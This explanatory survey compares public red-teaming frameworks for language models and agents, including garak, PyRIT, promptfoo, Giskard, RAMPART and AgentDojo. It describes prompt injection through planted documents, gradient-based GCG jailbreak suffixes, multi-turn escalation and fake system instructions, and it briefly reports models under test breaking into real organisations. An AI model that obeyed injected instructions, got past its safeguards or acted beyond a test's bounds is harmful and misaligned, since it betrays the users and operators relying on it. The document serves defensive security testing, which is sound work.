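# Public LLM red-teaming frameworks: shared design, advantages and practical limits

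## What public red-teaming frameworks are and the design they share

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. Computer security borrowed the term from warfare. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) use it for attempts to draw undesirable behaviour out of a language model, usually in conversation. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that replies to text with text. Red-teaming frameworks automate part of the adversary's work by sending hostile inputs to a language model, or to an application built on one, and recording which inputs make it misbehave. The best known include Nvidia's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, and promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns.

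The target is the model, application or agent under test. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions such as reading files, sending email or making payments. What counts as misbehaviour depends on the target's job. A bank's support assistant has failed if it recommends an investment fund, but doing so may be part of a stockbroker's assistant's job. Derczynski and colleagues conclude that an attack is possible only if the application builder's rules are explicit, since otherwise there is no rule to break. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, advises testers to begin by writing a threat model, which describes the system, its likely weaknesses and the circumstances in which someone might exploit them.

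An attack prompt is an input written to make the target break a rule. A jailbreak is an attack prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and the person typing it is normally the adversary. In prompt injection, the adversary hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email that somebody pastes into the conversation, and the model follows them instead of its user's or developer's instructions. The user may be innocent and may never see the hidden text. Practitioners use both terms loosely. Derczynski and colleagues, for example, list a widely circulated family of jailbreaks under prompt injection.

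A framework is public when anyone can obtain its source code and the licence lets them use it. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison in a directory of security tools, lists the licences as of 9 November 2026. Promptfoo, PyRIT, AgentDojo and Inspect were under the MIT licence, and garak, Giskard, DeepTeam and Tencent's A.I.G were under Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone run, copy, change and sell the code, as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. Apache 2.0 also explicitly grants patent rights and requires people who change a file to mark the change.

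These permissions cover only the tool's code. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a program on the tester's machine that requests its attacks from a cloud service run by Promptfoo. Any tool that uses a language model to write attacks or judge replies also needs access to such a model.

### One attack, from prompt to report

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) used garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval and found the same architecture in all four (*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*). Each tool runs a collection of attacks against a target, uses a component paired with the attacks to decide whether they worked, and reports the weaknesses it finds.

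Giskard's *How the Scan Works* uses a harmless running example that fits any of these tools. A retail bank has a support agent that answers questions about accounts, cards, payments and disputes. The agent must never give investment advice, and the bank wants to know whether it follows that rule.

The run begins with an attack source, which supplies a prompt. Here the prompt might be a friendly message from a customer who has received a bonus and wonders where to put it. The source may be a fixed attack set, which is written in advance and replayed unchanged in every run. It may also be an attacker model, a language model that writes prompts, called generated attacks, during the run. Giskard's attacker model works from the tester's short description of the agent, so a bank and a garden centre get different attacks. The two sources differ in when the prompts are written. A language model may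 have helped write a fixed set beforehand, as Brokman and colleagues point out. Giskard also lets testers save generated attacks and replay them later.

A transform may then automatically rewrite the prompt, for example by translating it into Portuguese or making it more formal, to test whether the agent still follows its rule. Many runs skip this step.

Next the message goes to an adapter, the code that sends inputs to a particular target and reads what the target does. For the bank's agent, the adapter would log in, put the question into the format the bank's server accepts, wait for the response, and extract the answer. Only the adapter depends on the details of the bank's systems, so the bank can replay the same attacks against next year's agent by changing just the adapter.

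The agent replies, and an evaluator decides whether the attack succeeded. The evaluator assigns a 1, meaning the attack succeeded, if the agent named a fund to buy, and a 0 if it declined and suggested a qualified adviser. Some evaluators only match patterns. For example, one check in a Giskard (2026) product announcement passes a support bot's greeting if it contains the word "Hi". Deciding whether a paragraph amounts to investment advice is harder, so for such questions many tools use a judge model, which is a language model that reads the conversation and returns a verdict.

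Finally, the tool stores the exchange and counts the labels. Most tools keep the conversations as well as the totals, so that a person can read what the agent wrote. PyRIT stores each prompt before and after any transform, as Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues explain in *PyRIT*. Without the original, a tester who finds a damaging reply to a translated or encoded message might have trouble working out what the message asked for.

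The sequence runs just once only when the attack is a single message. In a multi-turn attack it repeats, because each message depends on the target's last reply. In the version of PyRIT that Brokman and colleagues tested, the evaluator also decided after each reply in these attacks whether the conversation should continue. Promptfoo's client works in a similar way. It sends an attack, checks the reply and, if the attack failed, produces a follow-up that takes the earlier attempts into account. It stops when it finds a vulnerability or reaches a set number of attempts.

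### The attack success rate

The figure that most reports lead with is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that the evaluator marks as successful. For N attempts, let xᵢ be the i-th attack and yᵢ the target's reply to it, and let E be the evaluator, which returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. Then

ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ E(xᵢ, yᵢ), with i running from 1 to N.

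In a multi-turn attack, xᵢ and yᵢ stand for the two sides of a whole conversation. Some tools report the share of attempts that the target withstood, which Giskard calls the pass rate. If every attempt ends in a clear pass or fail, the ASR is 1 minus that share.

An ASR depends on the evaluator as well as on the target and the attacks. Suppose that 12 attack prompts ask the bank's agent for investment advice, and that the agent recommends a fund in 3 replies and politely declines in the other 9. An evaluator that correctly judges the meaning of each reply gives an ASR of 3/12, or 25%. A cruder evaluator might count any reply that contains the word "investment" as a successful attack. If the word appears in all 3 recommendations and in 5 of the refusals (such as "I'm afraid I can't offer investment advice"), the same 12 replies give an ASR of 8/12, or 67%. Brokman and colleagues found that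 the evaluators in all four tools make mistakes, so a reader needs to know which evaluator produced an ASR.

The number of attempts, N, also matters. The sample report in Giskard's guide has a row for prompt injection with 12 attempts and 3 failures, and a row for unauthorised advice with 0 attempts and 0 failures. The tool made no attempts to elicit unauthorised advice, so the ASR for that row is undefined, but the row looks like a clean result to anyone who reads only the failure column.

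### What the tools call each part

Terminology varies across these tools. The table draws on garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, Microsoft's component guide for PyRIT, and the guides from Promptfoo and Giskard.

| Part | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo | Giskard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack source | probe | seed dataset, attack | plugin | generator |
| Transform | buff | converter | strategy | no separate part |
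| Adapter | generator | prompt target | target | target |
| Evaluator | detector, then evaluator | scorer | evaluation engine | judge |
| Record of the run | report log | memory | results | SuiteResult |
| Part that runs the sequence | harness | attack | client | suite |

Several of these words will mislead someone who switches tools. In garak, a generator is the adapter, so named because the target behind it generates text, whereas a generator in Giskard writes the attacks. Garak's detector examines the reply, and its evaluator only converts the detector's judgments into pass or fail. PyRIT's "prompt target" is anything that can receive a prompt, including the system under test, the judge model, and even a storage account where a tester plants a document for another system to read later.

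A "strategy" in promptfoo is broader than a "transform" because it covers both simple re-encodings of a prompt and complete multi-turn attacks that involve an attacker model. PyRIT's "attack" is broader still because it combines all the other components and runs them. Lopez Munoz and colleagues called this component an "orchestrator" in their 2024 paper. A "scenario" is a single test case in Giskard, but a reusable package of attack strategies, datasets and scoring in Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*.

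Garak also pairs attacks with evaluators when it runs. Once a user names a model on the command line, the default harness runs the chosen probes one at a time. Each probe lists the detectors that suit it, and the harness applies them to the model's responses, so the user doesn't need to know which detector belongs to which probe. For example, a probe that tests whether the model invents software packages lists a detector that looks up the package names in a public registry.

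### The tools, grouped by purpose

Scanners come with ready-made attacks and need little more than a target to run them against.

- garak probes a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage, false claims and many other weaknesses.
- Giskard's scan writes attacks to fit a description of the agent and adds others from fixed sets.
- CyberSecEval, from Meta, concentrates on code: it tests whether a model writes insecure programs or helps with malicious ones.

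Programmable toolkits give a tester parts to assemble.

- PyRIT is a library in the programming language Python, with which red teams script their own attacks, multi-turn ones included.
- The Dreadnode SDK (software development kit) offers more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 evaluators by the count of Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. All three work at Dreadnode, the company that makes it. They describe the SDK as open source, while Agent Security Index lists Dreadnode's platform among the commercial products.

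Some tools are for developers who want to test a whole application or agent, often in continuous integration (CI), which runs tests automatically whenever the software changes.

- Promptfoo reads a configuration file that names the target, the attacks and the application's rules, and runs the tests from it.
- DeepTeam tests models and agents from Python.
- Scenario and RAMPART are two further frameworks for testing agents.
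- A.I.G, short for AI-Infra-Guard, comes from the Chinese company Tencent. It attacks agents and also scans the software around them for known flaws, including the servers that connect agents to outside tools.

Benchmarks and evaluation frameworks come from research. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a fixed scoring method, so that different people can compare results. An evaluation framework provides the tools for running tests, and the user decides what the tests contain.

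- HarmBench is a benchmark for comparing attacks on models and defences against them.
- AgentDojo, from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, measures prompt injection against agents and the defences meant to stop it.
- Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating models and agents.

These groups overlap, and other people classify the tools differently. Brokman and colleagues count PyRIT as a scanner, and CyberSecEval could also be grouped with the benchmarks. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could test a target directly, and sorted the tools on a scale from convenience to flexibility. It placed benchmark-style tools at the convenient end, with garak as the typical example. These tools can handle many tests at once but are tied to a fixed set of prompts. CSET placed evaluation harnesses such as Inspect at the flexible end, where testers must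 bring their own data and write some of their own code.

That distinction is useful for someone with little time or no programmers, but it fits garak less well than CSET's description implies. The version of garak that Derczynski and colleagues presented in 2024 already included an attacker model that adapts to the target's replies, and the project's current description lists "static, dynamic, and adaptive probes". PyRIT has expanded in the other direction. It began as a library for programmers and now includes a command-line scanner and a graphical interface, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT* package page. Giskard does both scanning and application testing, because its scan returns test cases in the same format as those a developer writes by hand. A team that finds a real weakness can keep the test and run it on every later version of its agent.

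The tools also share attacks. PyRIT and Giskard both include Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that starts with innocent prompts and escalates step by step, and promptfoo includes multi-turn attacks from Microsoft and Meta. If two of these tools find no problems with the bank's agent, the second result may add less evidence than it seems to, because both tools may have tried much the same attacks.

### What the tools took from security testing

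Much of this design is older than language models. Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets to it and analysing what comes back. Similarly, garak's probes send prompts to a model and its detectors analyse the responses. Contributors can package a newly published attack as a small module for everyone else to run, an idea taken from Metasploit, a shared library of working exploits for known software flaws. Garak's buffs follow fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program altered inputs until one causes a fault.

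PyRIT followed Counterfit, a tool Microsoft released in 2021 for attacking classical machine-learning systems such as image classifiers. Microsoft's red team built the new toolkit because Counterfit did not meet its needs for generative AI, where Microsoft (2024) found that the underlying principles and the possible points of attack had changed.

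## Connecting a tool to a model, an application or an agent

An adapter can pass on only what the target exposes. If the bank's support agent returns only text, no adapter can report which customer records the agent opened. The tester's access therefore limits both the attacks a tool can run and the failures it can detect. The first item on CSET's checklist for choosing a tool is whether the tool supports access to the system under test, and a later item is whether that access resembles what a real attacker would have. More access doesn't always make a test more realistic. The bank's customers can type into its chat window but can't download the model behind it, so an attack that needs the model's internals may find a weakness that no customer could exploit.

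### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its replies. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3, and run it on their own hardware. A tester with the weights can read the model's internal calculations and use them to build attacks.

The best-known attacks of this kind use gradients. The tester takes a request x that the model normally refuses and chooses the opening words t of a reply that would comply. The attack program then adds a string of tokens s to the request (tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads) and searches for the string that makes t most likely. It minimises the loss

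L(s) = −log p(t | x, s),

where p is the probability that the model gives to t after reading x and s. The gradient of L estimates how much the loss would fall if a different token stood at each position in s. In a method called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the program uses these estimates to draw up a shortlist of replacements, runs the model on the shortlist, keeps the replacement that lowers the loss most, and repeats. The finished string often looks like gibberish.

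Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, because the calculation works backwards through every layer. A tester who lacks them can run the search on a surrogate, an open-weight model that stands in for the target, and then replay the finished strings against the target. Dreadnode's *Release Notes* (2026) announced GCG and related methods in October and told users to supply a local open-weight model as the surrogate. Garak has a probe that replays precomputed GCG strings.

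A replayed string works only if the target responds to it much as the surrogate did. If it fails, this string does not transfer, but the target might still be vulnerable to a string computed on its own weights.

How realistic a gradient attack is depends on who can obtain the model's weights. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of open models have to defend against adversaries with full access and cannot fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. A gradient attack is therefore a realistic test of an open model, but it is closer to a worst case for a model that its developer offers only as an online service.

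Running the weights locally also keeps the model the same from one run to the next and avoids a provider's traffic limits. But the local model lacks the filters and standing instructions that a provider may add to its online service, so the tester is not testing the full system that customers use.

### A text-only model API

An API (application programming interface) is a connection through which one program sends requests to another. A text-only model API lets the tester send and receive text, which is enough for any attack that consists only of messages, including fixed attack sets, generated attacks, transforms and multi-turn attacks. Garak, PyRIT, promptfoo and CyberSecEval all work through this kind of API.

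The tester usually also controls the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the model, which ordinary users don't see. The bank could test the bare model with its agent's system prompt and check whether the model follows the rule on investment advice. This approximates the real agent but leaves out the bank's documents, login and tools. The tester can't use gradient methods or any other test that reads the model's internals.

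### A finished application

Most applications accept messages over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Promptfoo, PyRIT and garak can send attacks to a web address that the tester specifies. Giskard instead calls a Python function that the tester writes, and that function can contact the application.

The test now includes everything between the customer and the model. If the bank's agent looks up a fee in the wrong document and presents the result as investment advice, a test of the finished application can catch the error, which a test of the model alone would miss because it doesn't involve the document. The adapter also takes more work to write, because it may have to keep a conversation open across several messages or extract the reply from a web page. CSET advises teams to check that they have the skills to write such code before they choose a tool that needs it.

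The tester can no longer change the system prompt, and when the agent refuses, the tester can't easily tell whether the refusal came from the model, a filter or ordinary code. The tester also sees only the agent's replies, not its other actions. An agent that forwards a customer's statement to a stranger and then replies "Your disputes are up to date" would pass any test that checks only the reply.

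### An agent whose tool calls can be read

When an agent acts, its model writes a tool call, which software around the model carries out. The call is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as an email tool and a recipient. If the adapter can read these calls, the evaluator can check the recipient directly instead of inferring it from the agent's report of what it did.

Microsoft's *Authoring Tests*, a guide to RAMPART, distinguishes adapters by how much they report. Some report only text, others also report tool calls, and the most complete also report side effects, which are changes outside the conversation such as a web request or an altered file. A tool call doesn't always produce the intended side effect. For example, if an agent calls an email tool and receives an error, no email is sent.

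RAMPART, AgentDojo and Inspect all support tests at this level. The extra visibility usually requires cooperation from whoever runs the agent, because an outside tester with a chat window rarely has access to the agent's logs. This visibility matters most for prompt injection, where the user's request is harmless and the harm comes from what the agent does next.

### Why results do not carry over between a model and an application

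The bank's rule on investment advice exists only in its application, so a clean scan of the model alone doesn't show whether the application follows the rule. The application may also be vulnerable to attacks that don't work on the model alone. For example, once the agent reads letters that customers upload, anyone who can upload a letter can try to give the agent instructions.

Sinha and colleagues argue that individually safe components can interact in ways that make a system vulnerable, and that a system with insecure components can still be secure if the right controls surround them.

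An attack's success rate against an undefended agent can be a poor guide to its success rate against the same agent with defences. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo to run the same prompt injection against agents that all used OpenAI's GPT-4o and differed only in their defences. The attack succeeded in 57.7% of cases with no defence, 27.8% when the software repeated the user's request after the tool's output, and 8.0% when a separate detector screened that output. It never succeeded when a second language model rewrote the output to remove suspicious instructions.

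The defenses also made the agent worse at ordinary tasks, which an attack success rate does not measure. Without any attack, the agent completed 83% of these tasks undefended, 74% with the rewriting model and 41% with the detector.

The 0% result applies to GPT-4o combined with the rewriting model, not to GPT-4o alone. If the bank removes the rewriting step to save time, the earlier exposure returns. The result also depends on the attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues used attacks that adapted to the defence, the rewriting model let through 30% of the cases in AgentDojo's Slack suite.

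The code that links a model to its tools may also affect the result. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes a version of the benchmark for the Inspect framework and compares its results with AgentDojo's own leaderboard. For the same release of GPT-4o under the same named attack, the leaderboard result was 47.7% and the Inspect result was 31.4%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results were close, at 7.3% and 8.5%. Inspect runs the agent with its own tool-calling code, which may explain some of the difference for GPT-4o, though the versions of the tasks may also differ.

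A bank that wants to know whether its agent is safe therefore has to test the agent. Testing the bare model still helps the bank choose between models and trace faults. If an attack succeeds against both the agent and the bare model with the same system prompt, the bank's documents and tools are probably not the cause.

### What model providers allow

Most applications depend on a model that another company runs. A tester with a bank's full permission to attack its agent may therefore still be sending hostile messages to a model provider that hasn't agreed to the test. The open licences on garak and PyRIT don't give anyone the right to attack a particular target.

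Rate limits are the most common obstacle. A provider caps how many requests or tokens an account may send each minute and rejects anything above the cap. Suppose the cap is 60 requests a minute and each of AgentDojo's 949 test cases needs four requests. A full run then makes 3,796 requests and takes at least 63 minutes. An attacker model and a judge model will slow the run further if they use the same account.

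Rejected requests can also distort the results. If an adapter passes the provider's error message to the evaluator as the agent's reply, the evaluator finds no forbidden content and records that the target withstood the attack. According to Microsoft's *Overview* of RAMPART, the framework avoids this by giving failures of the connection or surrounding systems a separate "error" status. Where testers write their own adapters, they have to make this distinction themselves.

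Some providers also run input filters, which may block a message before it reaches the model. A block is a fair result when testing whether the whole service resists an attack, since a real attacker would meet the same filter, but it is a poor measure of the model, which never received the message. An adapter that records blocked messages separately lets the tester assess both the service and the model.

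Providers' usage policies can forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and a red-teaming tool makes thousands of them. A provider that notices the traffic may warn the account holder or suspend the account. If the bank ran its tests through the account that serves its customers, a suspension would also shut down the support agent. A separate test account reduces that risk, although a provider could still act against the whole organisation. Terms differ between providers and change over time, so a team needs to read the current ones and get written permission where they are unclear.

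Outside testers are in a weaker position because they have no contract with the application's owner either. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service and enforcement discourage good-faith research, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some companies ran access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute for independent access, partly because the companies choose who takes part.

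Their proposal combines a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows accepted rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under the technical one, it would protect such research from account suspension. The technical safe harbor is harder to carry out because a tester's jailbreak looks the same as an attacker's when it arrives. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted third parties such as universities could vouch for researchers, or that companies could offer a transparent appeals process. Both protections are voluntary, so a tester has them only where a company has committed to them.

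When the owner cooperates, testers can agree on rules of engagement before they begin. Red teams in computer security already do this, and Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams do the same. For the bank's agent, the rules could name the accounts and systems that testers may touch, the hours of testing, and the person to call if something breaks.

### How a RAMPART test runs

Microsoft released RAMPART in May 2026 so that developers could test an agent while building it. It uses parts of PyRIT, which Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes as better suited to security researchers who examine a finished system from outside. RAMPART tests are short Python programs that run in pytest, a widely used testing tool, so developers can keep them with their other tests.

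RAMPART's documentation lists one ready-made attack, XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack), which is Microsoft's name for prompt injection. RAMPART also has "probes", which check for behaviour the agent should show, nearly the opposite of what the word means in garak.

The developer supplies an adapter that opens sessions with the agent and declares how much of the agent's activity it can see. For the bank's agent, a test based on Microsoft's *XPIA* guide could run as follows.

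1. The test plants hostile text where the agent will find it, such as a customer's letter in the store of disputes. RAMPART calls such a place a surface. An optional add-on from Microsoft covers OneDrive, its file storage service, and developers write their own code for other places. The text can also travel as an attachment to a message, with no surface at all.
2. The test waits until the agent can find the letter, because a search index may need some time to pick up a new document. If the test moved on too early, the agent would never read the hostile text and would pass for the wrong reason.
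3. The test sends an ordinary request, the trigger, which might ask the agent to summarise this week's disputes.
4. The adapter returns the agent's reply, along with any tool calls and side effects it observed. An evaluator then looks for the forbidden action, in this case a call to the email tool with a recipient outside the bank. It checks after every turn, and the test stops as soon as the evaluator finds one.
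5. The test removes the planted text, even if an error interrupted the run.
6. RAMPART reports the agent as unsafe if the evaluator detected the action and as safe if it did not, unless there was too little evidence or an error occurred.

The guide states that triggers are never adversarial, because the attack is in the planted text. But in one of its examples, an attacker model plays a social engineer and tries to talk the agent into running commands. Such a test combines two attacks, so if the agent fails, the tester cannot tell whether the planted text or the conversation caused the failure.

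An evaluator that looks for tool calls can't detect any if the adapter returns only text, so every agent would appear safe. RAMPART therefore changes a safe verdict to "undetermined" when the adapter has declared that it sees only text and no tool calls appeared.

This correction works only if the declaration is accurate. If a developer declares that the adapter reports tool calls but forgets to write the code that collects them, the verdict stays "safe". According to Microsoft's authoring guide, an empty list means "no observations" and does not prove that nothing happened. Developers can check the adapter by asking the agent for a harmless action, such as sending an email to a test address, and confirming that the call appears in the results.

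Agents can behave differently in response to the same message, so RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe results. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* guide gives an example in which a test passes if at least 80% of its trials are safe, but it also states that a single unsafe trial makes the whole group fail. These rules conflict when, for example, nine of ten trials are safe. Microsoft's *CI Integration* guide mentions only the 80% rule for the same kind of test. A team that wants failed tests to block a release would need to check which rule its version applies.

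### How AgentDojo is built

RAMPART connects to an existing agent. AgentDojo also provides simulated workplaces, with invented emails, files and bank accounts. A researcher puts a model or a complete agent into them and measures how well it works and how often an injection diverts it.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has tools that the agent can call and a state that records every message, booking and payment. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill stored in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, and each pair is a test case.

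In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attack text is in a file the agent has to read. Each user task has a list of the tool calls that solve it, which helps researchers place attacks where the agent will look. After the run, one function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The first function compares the environment before and after the run and may also read the agent's answer.

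Debenedetti and colleagues chose such checks over a judge model because a successful injection might take over the judge as well. For the same reason, they did not use a language model to simulate the tools.

AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it, and utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite an injection. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The utility figures matter because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also tests the injection tasks as ordinary user requests, which shows whether the agent can do them. Without this check, an agent that can't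 book a hotel may appear to resist an injection that tells it to book one.

The benchmark has grown since 2024. The table compares the first version's counts, from Debenedetti and colleagues, with those for version 1.2.1, from *SecOPD* (2026) and Inspect Evals.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks, 2024 | Test cases, 2024 | Injection tasks, v1.2.1 | Test cases, v1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
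| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

All the growth came from eight new injection tasks in the Workspace environment, each paired with 40 user tasks. Workspace now supplies 59% of the test cases, up from 38%, so an overall score for version 1.2.1 depends much more on how an agent handles email and files.

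According to a U.S. Department of Commerce listing, the US government's AI safety institute wrote new Workspace attacks that aim to steal large amounts of data, and AgentDojo's maintainers adopted them. The institute's own version also adds a terminal, where an injection may try to make the agent run harmful commands, and drops some tasks the institute considered poor. The removals may explain why Inspect Evals, which includes the terminal tasks, lists 20 Slack user tasks instead of 21.

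Researchers were still using version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo in the second half of 2026. *SecOPD* used all 949 test cases in August, while *Render Before Reading* (2026) used 130 pairs in September. Two papers that report AgentDojo results may therefore have used different sets of test cases.

Later papers have found problems with the benchmark. *AgentDyn* (2026) calculates that AgentDojo's user tasks take only three steps on average, too few to show how well a defence works on long tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some injections overwrite information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't finish the task. They also found that some checks were too strict. One requires the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right summary and then a second message fails. After they fixed such problems,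 GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 61% to 72%, with no change to the agent. They recommend their corrected version for future work.

The standard attack has also weakened, so a low score on it is now weak evidence that an agent is safe. In *AutoDojo* (2026), it succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent Chinese model, without any added defence. With a detector called PIGuard, the standard attack never succeeded, but attacks that a program generated for the test succeeded in 8.2% of cases. Anticipating this problem, Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks adapted to each defence, and warned against treating it as a fixed set. Inspect Evals, however, includes only one ready-made attack and notes that the American and British institutes have developed better ones that are not public.

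### Resetting the agent and containing its actions

An agent may delete a file, move money or write a note to its own memory during a test. If the next trial starts from that altered state, its result partly reflects the previous trial. Tests of a chat model mostly avoid this problem because the tester can open a new conversation for each trial.

AgentDojo is easy to reset because its emails and bank accounts are objects in a program's memory, so each test case can start from a fresh copy. No real message leaves the simulation, and the checks can compare the complete state before and after each test. However, the simulation is less realistic than a deployed system. A real bank's agent has its own tools and data, which someone would have to rebuild in AgentDojo before testing the agent there.

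RAMPART can test the agent itself, but it resets less between trials. Each repeated trial gets a new session, which clears the conversation, and the cleanup step removes the planted text. Neither step recalls an email the agent has sent. If the agent saved the hostile instruction in long-term memory, a new session may not erase it. The first of ten trials could then cause the other nine to fail, and the report would show ten failures instead of one.

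Microsoft tells developers to log a failed cleanup and let the test continue, so a leftover document may affect later trials unless somebody reads the log. The sample code in the authoring guide restores a file's old contents after the test but doesn't delete files the test created, so a developer who plants a new document needs to add that step.

The safest way to test the bank's agent is to use a complete test copy with invented customers, which the team restores from a saved snapshot before every trial. The snapshot has to include the agent's memory and search index as well as its files. The snapshot also helps others repeat the work. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 benchmarks and 22 red-teaming studies of agents that had published code or data, and found that incomplete records of the agent's state made results harder to reproduce.

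Resetting the test system can't undo effects outside it, so the team also has to contain the agent's actions while it runs. The email tool can deliver to a dummy mail server, and the payment tool can write to a practice ledger. These substitutes need to accept and record the agent's requests, because an agent that receives an error may stop before the evaluator sees the harmful action. The agent should also have passwords that work only in the test copy.

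Agents that can run commands need stronger barriers, since they may reach the internet without using the tools the team has replaced. Inspect Evals runs AgentDojo's terminal tasks in Docker, which packages software in a container separate from the rest of the computer. However, an ordinary Docker container can still open connections to the outside. The team has to block all outgoing traffic except to the addresses the test needs, such as the model provider's, and then try to reach a forbidden address from inside the container to confirm that the block works.

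On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into three real organisations because of misconfigured evaluations. Those evaluations tested the models' hacking capabilities and did not use the frameworks compared here.

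## How attacks are produced

Once a team has connected a tool to its agent, the result depends on which attacks the tool sends. A fixed attack set lets the team repeat the test exactly, but it was written without knowledge of the bank or its rule on investment advice. An attacker model can write prompts that suit the bank, but the prompts will differ from run to run. The model may also refuse to write attacks, and using a hosted model means sending it details of the application.

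### Fixed attack sets

Many of garak's probes replayed fixed prompts when Derczynski and colleagues described them in 2024. Each probe targets one kind of weakness, and a run can send thousands of prompts. One probe asks questions that a model can't feasibly answer and checks whether it gives a definite wrong answer. Another uses characters that are invisible on screen but that a model may still read. For a probe on abusive language, Derczynski and colleagues selected the prompts from a published collection that were most likely to make models continue with abuse.

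CyberSecEval builds its fixed set from flawed code. According to Brokman and colleagues, Meta's security experts wrote rules that recognise insecure programming practices, and the Insecure Code Detector uses those rules to find examples for two kinds of test. An autocomplete test gives the model the ten lines before an insecure line of code and checks whether it repeats the mistake. An instruction test describes the task in ordinary language and asks the model to write the code. A developer could send either prompt during normal work, so these tests measure how safely a model codes by default more than how well it resists an adversary. The same detector then inspects the model's code, so flaws that Meta's rules don't cover are missing from both the tests and the results.

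A fixed set of prompts lets testers repeat a test exactly. If the bank's agent fails on 14 of 500 prompts in March and on 6 of the same 500 in April, the prompts can't explain the change, though chance still might, because the agent can answer the same prompt differently on different days. Testers can also read every prompt before sending it, and they don't need a second language model to write the prompts.

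The drawback is that a general set may fit the system being tested poorly. It may contain hundreds of requests for malicious code and none for investment advice, so the bank's agent could pass every test without being asked the one question the bank cares about. Derczynski and colleagues warn that a fixed plan can make a test brittle and covers only a limited part of what people could type. Public prompts also become less effective as developers train new models to resist them.

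When Brokman and colleagues tested four general-purpose models in 2024, the tools that relied mainly on fixed prompts reported higher success rates than those that relied on generated ones. Each tool used its own evaluator, so differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. The targets were also bare models with no special rules, so attacks written for a particular application had little to exploit.

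### Attacks written from a description of the application

With both Giskard and promptfoo, the tester describes the application and a language model then writes attacks to suit it. The version of Giskard that Brokman and colleagues examined in 2024 added a step between the description and the attacks. For the bank's agent, this step would work as follows.

1. The tester describes the agent's job and its rule against investment advice.
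2. For most kinds of attack, Giskard adds a list of requirements, which are statements of what a good reply must or must not do. Some lists come with the tool. For others, a language model writes the list from the description, and one requirement might be that the agent never recommends a particular investment.
3. An attacker model receives the description and the requirements and writes messages that might lead the agent to break them. It could invent customers with different reasons for wanting advice, such as an inheritance or an approaching retirement.
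4. The agent replies, and the evaluator checks each reply against the same requirements.

The attacker model and the evaluator take their definition of failure from the same requirements. The tester can also review these requirements before the run, and a missing rule is easier to notice in a short list than in a few hundred prompts.

A mistake in the list of requirements affects both the attacks and the evaluation. If the tester describes the agent only as "a support agent for a bank", the model that writes the requirements may omit the rule on investment advice. No attack will then test that rule, and the evaluator won't check for violations of it. The model might also add a requirement that the bank doesn't have, such as never discussing interest rates. The report would then count answers as failures even though the bank considers them good service.

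In Promptfoo, the tester states the application's purpose in a configuration file and selects plugins, each of which covers one type of failure, such as revealing private data or recommending a competitor. In *Promptfoo vs Garak*, Promptfoo's co-founder Ian Webster gives the example of a human resources chatbot. The attacks include a request for colleagues' salaries, a message from someone claiming to be the chief executive, and a fake system instruction to ignore the privacy rules.

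The salary request depends on knowing what the chatbot does. The other two use familiar tactics, false authority and fake instructions, with human resources details added. Generated attacks may therefore vary more in subject than in method. Webster, whose own product competes with garak, contrasts generated attacks with garak's "static" prompts and describes garak as focused on single messages. However, garak has included a multi-turn attacker model since 2024.

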